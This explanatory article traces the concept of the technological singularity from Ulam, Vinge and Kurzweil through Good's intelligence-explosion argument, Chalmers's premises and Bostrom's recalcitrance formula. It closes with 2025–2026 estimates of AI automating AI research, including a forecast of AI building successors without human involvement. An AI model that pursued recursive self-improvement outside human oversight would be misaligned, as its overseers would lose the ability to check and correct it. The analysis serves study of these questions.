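# Is AI the Same as the Singularity? How the Superintelligence Debate Framed Machine Intelligence

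## What AI, superintelligence and the singularity each mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a branch of computer science that involves building machines for tasks that otherwise take human thought. AI also means the machines themselves, from chess programs to the large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text) behind today's chatbots. The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technical change becomes unlike anything in earlier history, driven in most versions of the idea by intelligence greater than any human's.

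"AI" and "the singularity" are not synonyms. AI has existed since the 1950s, while the singularity has not happened and may never happen. Neither implies the other. Software can beat every living chess player without causing a singularity, and Vernor Vinge, the writer who did most to define the singularity, thought that enhancing human beings was probably an easier way to reach it than building machine minds.

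Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can, though researchers have never agreed on a definition. Superintelligence, in a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This could be a machine or a person with a sufficiently altered brain. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, while the singularity is an event or period that reaching such a level might set off. The usual mechanism is an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, faster each time.

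The meaning of "AI" has changed more than that of the other terms. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, points out that textbooks tend to define the field by whatever problems look hard but solvable at the time of writing. In the 1970s competent chess was such a problem. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, and by 2016 a phone could play at grandmaster level. As the meaning of "AI" shifted, experts began using "AGI" or "human-level AI" for the point at which machines rival people across a wide enough range of abilities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) complained about the same shift in *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that as long as machines fall short at anything, sceptics will treat that ability as permanently human.

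### The remark that Ulam wrote down

The term "singularity" is borrowed from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function has no defined value. For example, y = 1/x is undefined at x = 0, and y grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. Kurzweil traces its use for a rupture in human history to John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped develop the modern computer.

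*John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memorial article about his friend, gives a second-hand account of a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

That one sentence is Ulam's whole account of the conversation. He gives no date, uses no quotation marks and does not say which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Just before it, he describes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science. The passage does not mention thinking machines, although Ulam discusses von Neumann's work on computing and automata a few pages later. Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and warned him that it had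 been written in haste. Ulam still had time to correct it, so the letter does not discredit the sentence, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact wording.

Later writers have relied on the sentence anyway. Kurzweil prints it as von Neumann's own words and uses an ellipsis to cut the half about changes in the mode of human life, leaving only the part about technology. Vinge was more careful in *Technological Singularity* (1993), noting that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

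### Vinge's four routes

Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He wrote about a "technological singularity" in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, but his 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored established the term's modern meaning. In it, he argued that the creation of intelligence greater than human would cause the rupture that von Neumann had described only vaguely. Without such intelligence, Vinge thought, accelerating technology would only produce riches that society never properly absorbed.

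He saw four ways in which it might happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake", in his word, and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people using them, come to act as a superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

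Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, only the one that relies on computers alone is an AI project in the ordinary sense. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification (IA), and thought IA would very likely prove easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. In 1993 he reckoned that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to treat interface design as seriously as AI, and his suggested projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and direct links between nerves and silicon.

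Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, whose power had followed a steady curve for decades. He extended that curve to predict greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend teased that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

At an August 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge conceded, there might never be a singularity. Hardware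 improvement would instead level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to push it further. People would have a golden age of very capable gadgets, but no further progress.

In October 2026 his window has a little over four years left to run.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from accelerating technological growth rather than from a superhuman mind. He argues that engineers use the best products of one stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the last. As a technology gets cheaper, investors put more money into it, and the rate of growth increases. Every method eventually reaches a limit (transistors can only shrink so far), but another then takes over and the growth continues.

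As evidence, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. In his view, Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, described only the fifth in a series of computing technologies, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

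He then extends the argument from computers to technology as a whole. He claims that the overall pace of technical progress doubles every decade, continuing an acceleration that began with biological evolution. From this he derives his best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will see on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade is credited with the pace it reaches at its end, or 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), and about 14,800 if the doubling is smooth. The difference hardly matters to an argument about orders of magnitude, but it matters much more whether "progress" is a quantity that anyone can measure.

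The general pace of innovation is harder to measure than computing speed per dollar. Kurzweil estimates it from the shrinking gaps between milestones such as the first cells, spoken language, printing and the personal computer. People who compile such lists may give too much weight to recent events. Kurzweil replies that fifteen lists by different compilers, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't rule out a bias toward recent events, because all fifteen compilers were looking back from roughly the same time. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil takes the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable and not just likely, but a curve fitted to past data can't prove that.

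Kurzweil's later numbers allow a partial check. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that, after inflation, the computing power a dollar buys grew about 11,200-fold in the eighteen years from 2005. That is one doubling every sixteen months, a figure Kurzweil also gives. If the yearly doubling of 2001 had held steady, the factor would have been about 260,000, and he had expected the doubling to speed up. Growth in this measure therefore stayed exponential, without the levelling-off that Vinge named as the sign of no singularity, but it did not accelerate as the law requires.

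Kurzweil uses the law to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He will count AI as human-level when a machine passes a valid Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine has to converse in writing so well that nobody can tell it from a person. By the singularity, he expects people to have merged with their machines, extended their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and multiplied their intelligence by millions. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page-by-page summary of his 2005 book published by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, he puts the singularity in the 2040s because the events of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects the computing capacity that people produce each year to be a billion times more powerful than all human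 intelligence was in 2005.

For the singularity's most famous advocate, then, AI at the human level is one of the things that lead up to it.

Kurzweil has not moved these dates. He first gave 2029 for the Turing test in 1999, and *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from itmania.hu, said he was standing by his forecast in September 2026. His singularity was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now. A popular joke, which the economist John Quiggin (2026) uses in *The Singularity has been postponed*, likens superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. The joke may fit the field, but it doesn't fit Kurzweil's forecast. The 2029 date will also be hard for him to evade. Although Turing never specified how to run his test, Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur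 Mitch Kapor, under rules that the two men made harder than most versions.

### Three schools, and where they collide

By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for several different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted these arguments into three schools and described a modest core claim and a strong claim for each.

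He called Kurzweil's school accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people have already seen, though they expect about the same amount. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows curves smooth enough to predict when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole from which no light returns. In this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and once technology improves on those brains, the future becomes different in kind and far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can say anything about that future, because knowing what a superhuman mind will do requires being as clever as it is, just as knowing where Deep Blue will move requires playing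 chess as well as Deep Blue.

Advocates of the third school, the intelligence explosion, include Good and Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this idea, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit.

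The three core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them, but their strong versions are incompatible. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The strong event horizon claim rules out any such forecast, while the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, since minds running at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, because someone who says that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable cannot also predict that it will advance rapidly to the physical limits.

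The event horizon looks like the weakest of the three strong claims. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still bet sensibly on who will win. In 2001 Kurzweil rejected the claim outright and held that people can make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. By 2024 he was conceding that nobody can say with confidence what that life will be like. The two statements are compatible, though only barely, and the later one is closer to Vinge's view.

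The scheme is better at classifying claims than people. Vinge appears only under the event horizon, yet he also describes a runaway in which superhuman minds create still better ones on a shorter timescale, and he gets his dates by extending a hardware curve. Yudkowsky also wrongly credits him with coining the word "singularity", which Ulam had already used in print in 1958. Vinge is more likely to have originated the thesis that goes with the word.

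### Eden's three ingredients and two kinds of mind

Yudkowsky separates the accounts of the singularity, while Eden looks for what they share. After co-editing a 2013 volume of essays on the subject, with rebuttals by critics, Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is the ever faster growth of some quantity, such as computing per dollar, economic output or intelligence itself. Discontinuity is a turning point past which earlier ways of understanding the world fail.

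This checklist is useful, but it fits poorly with both the early and late accounts of the singularity. Von Neumann's remark, which Eden calls canonical, does not involve superintelligence. Kurzweil insists that growth rates will remain finite and that there will be no mathematical rupture, only a break for people who have not enhanced their brains and cannot keep up. His account meets Eden's test only if discontinuity means a break in what humans can follow, not a jump in any measured quantity.

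Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier leaps in complexity. Eden finds this a powerful counterargument to the singularity. Chaisson expects superintelligence but not a singularity, a position that gets lost when people use the two words interchangeably.

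Eden also distinguishes two scenarios by who becomes superintelligent. In one, software minds do, and authors often describe the result as a catastrophe. In the other, humans do by merging with their technology, and authors usually describe a victory over disease and ageing. He complains that the same word therefore stands for both one of the greatest threats to humanity and humanity's most magnificent transcendence.

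The distinction between amplifying human intelligence and building a machine mind is sound, but the assumption that amplification is safer is less well supported. Vinge hoped it would be safer but could not convince himself. He thought enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, whereas a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Kurzweil's view does not fit neatly into either category, since his merged humans of the 2040s do nearly all their thinking on machine hardware.

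### Four cases

A chess program is AI by any textbook definition, and a good one now plays better than any human. It is not AGI, because it can do nothing else, and it is not superintelligent for the same reason, since superintelligence by definition covers virtually all domains. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later, but human affairs outside chess carried on. One could say that a chess program creates a small event horizon, since no human can reliably guess its moves, but this unpredictability is limited to chess.

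Today's general-purpose models are harder to place. They write essays and computer code, pass professional examinations and hold conversations on almost anything. In 2024 Kurzweil called GPT-4 and Gemini, then the leading models, encouraging steps towards general intelligence, and their successors have gone much further. People now dispute whether the best of them already amount to AGI, and the dispute can continue indefinitely because the term has no agreed definition. These systems greatly outdo humans at some tasks but fall short at others, so they do not meet the definition of superintelligence. This unevenness may mean that AGI hardly exists as a separate stage, because by the time a machine's weakest abilities reach the human level, its others will be far above it. Kurzweil observes that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to play dumb to do so, since solving any mathematics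 problem instantly would give it away. As for the singularity, a model that writes code can help build the next model, which is one link in Good's loop, but this can speed up research for years without producing a break.

Superintelligence might arrive slowly, with machines overtaking people in one field after another over many decades while institutions adapt and no single year stands out. On Eden's definition this would be superintelligence without a singularity, and it would not surprise Chaisson. Kurzweil could still call it a singularity if change became deep and fast enough, because he defines the singularity as a future period, not a moment. Vinge's paper supports either answer, since it calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" in one passage and says the same of the intellectual runaway in another. He could treat both as the essence because he expected them to come together.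 Anyone who doubts that they will has to choose which one defines the singularity, and most of the later disagreement about how fast machines might improve themselves depends on that choice.

The remaining case is a singularity without AI. Biologists might learn to raise human intelligence, the enhanced people might include better biologists, and within a generation ordinary humans might no longer be able to follow what is going on. This scenario has all of Eden's ingredients and the feedback loop, and the superintelligence in it is human. It requires no AI, except whatever the laboratories use as tools. Nobody has shown that biology could deliver improvements this large or this fast, and a generation of children takes much longer than a generation of chips. That is a good reason to expect machines to get there first, but it doesn't affect what "singularity" means.

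### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing proposes his test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation |
| 1958 | Ulam publishes his recollection of the "essential singularity" conversation |
| 1965 | I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 1983 | Vinge writes about a technological singularity in *Omni* |
| 1993 | Vinge sets out four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and a window of 2005 to 2030 |
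| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess |
| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*, with 2045 as the date |
| 2007 | Yudkowsky separates the three schools |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2026 | The US executive branch adopts "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI |

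## The intelligence explosion argument, premise by premise

In one paragraph of his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good made the argument that links AI to the singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

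Good hoped for this outcome. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later writers, including Yudkowsky, quote that sentence without its condition.

The first step of the inference is sound. If people design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it should be able to design one better than itself. But this doesn't establish an "explosion", because Good's definition doesn't specify how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to design. Even an endless series of improvements can add up to only a small gain.

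### Chalmers's three premises

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's paragraph into premises that critics could attack one at a time. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, uses "AI" here in a narrower sense than usual, for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

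1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their existing ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban and a lack of interest. A lack of ability would make a premise false rather than count as a defeater. Without this restriction, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to build the next system.

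Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thought years might be a reasonable guess for the later steps. Someone who expects the move from AI+ to AI++ to take thirty years can therefore accept the whole argument, though few people would call that an explosion. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he defined a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence. On its conservative timescales, the numbered argument supports superintelligence but not necessarily a singularity in that sense.

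The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk and complained on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises. The paper defines the terms and gives reasons for the premises, but its definitions still assume that intelligence is one thing that people can measure and compare across very different systems.

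Chalmers therefore offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence." It requires a capacity, G, that grows along with the ability to build systems with more G. Programming skill might be such a capacity. It also requires a capacity that people care about, H, such as scientific reasoning, that rises whenever G rises far enough. If engineers can build a machine with more G than they have, G will grow explosively and H will rise with it. This answers critics who think "general intelligence" is a myth, but the argument then depends on the link between G and H, and a machine might become extremely good at programming while remaining mediocre at negotiating peace.

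### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments that human-level AI is possible. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer could match the human mind, partly because of Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thinking does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols. Chalmers replies that his premise doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses them too.

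The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but for this argument he stipulates that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, judged by a system's physical outputs. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. None of the premises is about consciousness, so someone certain that machines can never feel anything can accept them all.

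The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sex regularly produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't an extendible method because having better sex doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Running many copies at high speed could, however, help people find an extendible method. Chalmers expected conventional programming, artificial evolution and machine learning to be extendible.

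Machine learning, the method behind today's models, has proved extendible so far. But developers have had to use rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve it, which makes it harder to say that the method can be extended "easily". A critic could also argue that humans already have the highest possible intelligence, or that there is no easy path from human intelligence to anything higher. Chalmers finds this implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had just reached the limit.

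### The proportionality thesis

Good's reasoning mainly supports the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers imagines a sequence in which each system creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. The sequence continues only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

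It could fail through diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to a ceiling only about 21 per cent above the starting point, so the machines would go on improving forever without getting near superintelligence.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues against the thesis by distinguishing the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. A machine could be far better than people at a task but no better at improving its own performance. Chalmers had already argued that small differences in design ability seem to have huge effects, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have produced nothing comparable. The example suggests that talent matters, but it compares two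 people at one moment, whereas the thesis is about gains over many generations of machines. Turing also built on other people's mathematics and engineering.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, emphasized that last point in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions, so improving a single brain or machine would not set off an intelligence explosion. He also pointed out that science already improves itself. Discoveries lead to better instruments, and the number of researchers keeps growing, yet in his view scientific progress is roughly linear.

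Yudkowsky replied later that year. Among other things, he pointed out that chimpanzees raised by humans don't develop human abilities, so culture alone can't explain those abilities. The record of science is also weaker evidence than Chollet supposed, because scientists' brains have stayed much the same, while Good's argument concerns what happens when the researchers themselves get better. Chollet does show that, besides a good design for a mind, a machine would need experiments, equipment and data, which its intelligence wouldn't make available any sooner.

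### Faster is not the same as smarter

Popular accounts often mix the intelligence explosion with a simpler idea, the speed explosion. Chalmers takes it from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985, and from a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are human-level AIs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the same two years of work, as they experience it, takes one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months and the one after that three:

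2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, so speed passes every finite level within four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence also passes every finite level in that time.

In this scenario, however, speed grows much faster than intelligence. After ten generations, with about a day and a half of the four years left, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, by which time speed has multiplied by more than 500 trillion. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out literal infinity, but a limit on speed need not do much damage to the argument. If speed stops rising after the tenth doubling, each further generation takes about 17 hours, and the remaining 39 take four weeks. The argument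 depends much more on whether each generation can keep producing a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent.

It also assumes that the whole design cycle consists of thinking. If building the chips takes six months of every cycle, and faster thinking can't shorten that time, the cycles take 2 years, 1.25 years, 0.875 years and so on, but never less than six months. Speed ends up doubling about twice a year, but it never reaches infinity. Ord (2026) shows more generally, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, that however large the improvements become, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero.

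A speed explosion might not make anything more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants and surroundings run on the same computer. If someone doubles the computer's speed, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they have a window onto the outside world, which now seems to move at half speed. People outside see events in the virtual world speed up until they can no longer follow them, although nobody inside has become more intelligent. Hutter also asks whether, of two programs that give identical answers to every question, the faster one is more intelligent. He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. Walsh similarly argues that a dog whose brain ran at enormous speed would still be unlikely to play chess.

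Hutter thinks speed matters when a thinker speeds up but its surroundings do not. The thinker then has more time to consider each observation, so its decisions should improve, at least until it runs short of new information. Many search and planning programs give better answers when they have more time. Anyone who judges intelligence by results will therefore find it hard to separate from speed. An organisation that did a century of competent engineering in a year would look superhuman from outside, even if no mind in it was above average.

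### Bostrom's formula and three possible futures

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the disagreement as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort, but at some point the system may supply most of it itself. To model that later stage, one can set optimisation power equal to the system's intelligence, I. What happens next depends on recalcitrance, R:

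- **R stays constant.** With R = c, dI/dt = I/c, so intelligence grows exponentially.
- **R rises in proportion to I.** With R = cI, the system gets cleverer exactly as fast as the problem gets harder. Then dI/dt = 1/c, which is linear growth.
- **R falls as I rises.** With R = c/I, dI/dt = I²/c. Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = 1/(1 − t/c), which becomes infinite when t = c.

If c is ten years and intelligence starts at 1, improvement begins at 10 per cent a year in all three cases:

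| Years elapsed | R rises with I | R constant | R falls as 1/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |

After a year, the highest figure is only about 1 per cent above the lowest, so it would be very hard to tell from early measurements which future was coming.

The formula can't settle the matter, because nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance separately from the improvement it resists. Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In Hutter's example, a chess program's skill rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1, but its intelligence goes to infinity if measured as 1/(1 − skill). Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some scales, such as a logarithmic one, and asks for a scale that fits people's intuitive sense of intelligence.

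There are also more than three possibilities. Ord writes the usual model as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is some measure of the AI's ability. Linear growth has r = 0, exponential growth has r = 1, and the table's case that reaches infinity has r = 2, although any r above 1 would also reach it. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as the exponential of an exponential and remains finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Such a model is useful if it fits some large part of the rise before limits take over.

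The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that recalcitrance should rise, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Moore's law is a standard example. Nicholas Bloom and other economists (2020) found that doubling chip density had come to require about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow rapidly just to keep progress steady, whereas an intelligence explosion requires progress to accelerate.

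The best reply accepts this and asks how quickly the research effort can grow. Ord starts from a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas appear at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth can't remain exponential. But if AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it runs, every gain in A also adds researchers. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. So even if Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, he could be wrong about the explosion if the artificial workforce grows quickly enough to compensate.

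Researchers have tried to estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research. Progress accelerates after full automation if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but warns that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, and so in the amount of AI labour, but not in how intelligent each AI is.

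### One machine or a whole economy

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether the feedback loop would run within one AI project or across the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a single project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought innovations were too numerous and too widely scattered for one project to do this. He expected AI projects to buy, copy and borrow from one another, and the economy to speed up as a whole.

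Hanson found acceleration itself plausible. In his account of economic history, which Hutter summarises, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another similar jump would make it double every month or even every week. Hanson could therefore accept all of Chalmers's premises, none of which requires the improvement to happen inside one machine or one company.

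Yudkowsky answered that unchanged human brains produced all the earlier growth, so that growth is a poor guide to what happens once the brains themselves improve. This is a fair objection to extending Hanson's pattern into the future, but it doesn't show that one project would get far ahead of the others. That also depends on how easily rivals can copy its methods.

### AI doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

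For decades, neither side had a feedback loop to examine, but companies now report figures from the early stages of one. Chan and colleagues collect several of these figures. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic based this second measure on ratings by its own models.

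AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up with no increase in human researchers or computing power. In its model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in AI capability from better algorithms. The paper puts the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both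 seem to have roughly tripled each year. It puts the gain from better algorithms at about 6.5. The gain in research effort from more capable AI therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

To reach the threshold, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain between the two models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Anthropic staff later reported working four times as productively with AI, which comes to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey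 of technical workers by the research organisation METR, would come to only about 4 per cent per point.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If the return to research is 1.9, at the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, which the generous 9 per cent figure exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say that the benefit from each extra point has probably been rising. Chan and colleagues also think that the threshold hasn't been crossed but that newer systems are probably approaching it. On present evidence, a loop exists and is getting stronger, but it probably can't sustain an acceleration without more people and chips.

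Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee the explosion that Good called unquestionable. Cunningham and colleagues show that it may not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or another input becomes scarce. Partial automation has a tighter limit. If AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore distinguishes AI that does its existing tasks more efficiently from AI that can do new ones. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research because some tasks still need people, while new abilities reduce the number of those tasks. Tadepalli also notes that the field has no agreed way to measure how much AI research AI has automated.

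Some delays would remain even without people. A training run for a frontier model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum for Ord's generation time unless developers can improve a model without training a new one from scratch. Experiments also use computing power, and researchers don't yet know whether experiments will need more of it as models grow. Chan and colleagues calculate that if none of these bottlenecks mattered and the return to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast within about eighteen months of full automation. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a better than 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement, which would only start the eighteen-month period.

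Chalmers's worry about G and H has also become more concrete. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as coding, mathematics and algorithm design, where a machine can quickly check its own work. Abilities that matter more to the wider economy could lag far behind. AI companies might then have a feedback loop in their laboratories while most human affairs carried on much as before. Discoveries in the narrow fields could still spill over into other areas, however.

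Political and social resistance, one kind of defeater, is also visible. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They think such resistance could stop an acceleration even where the technology would support one.

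## Intelligence defined as capability

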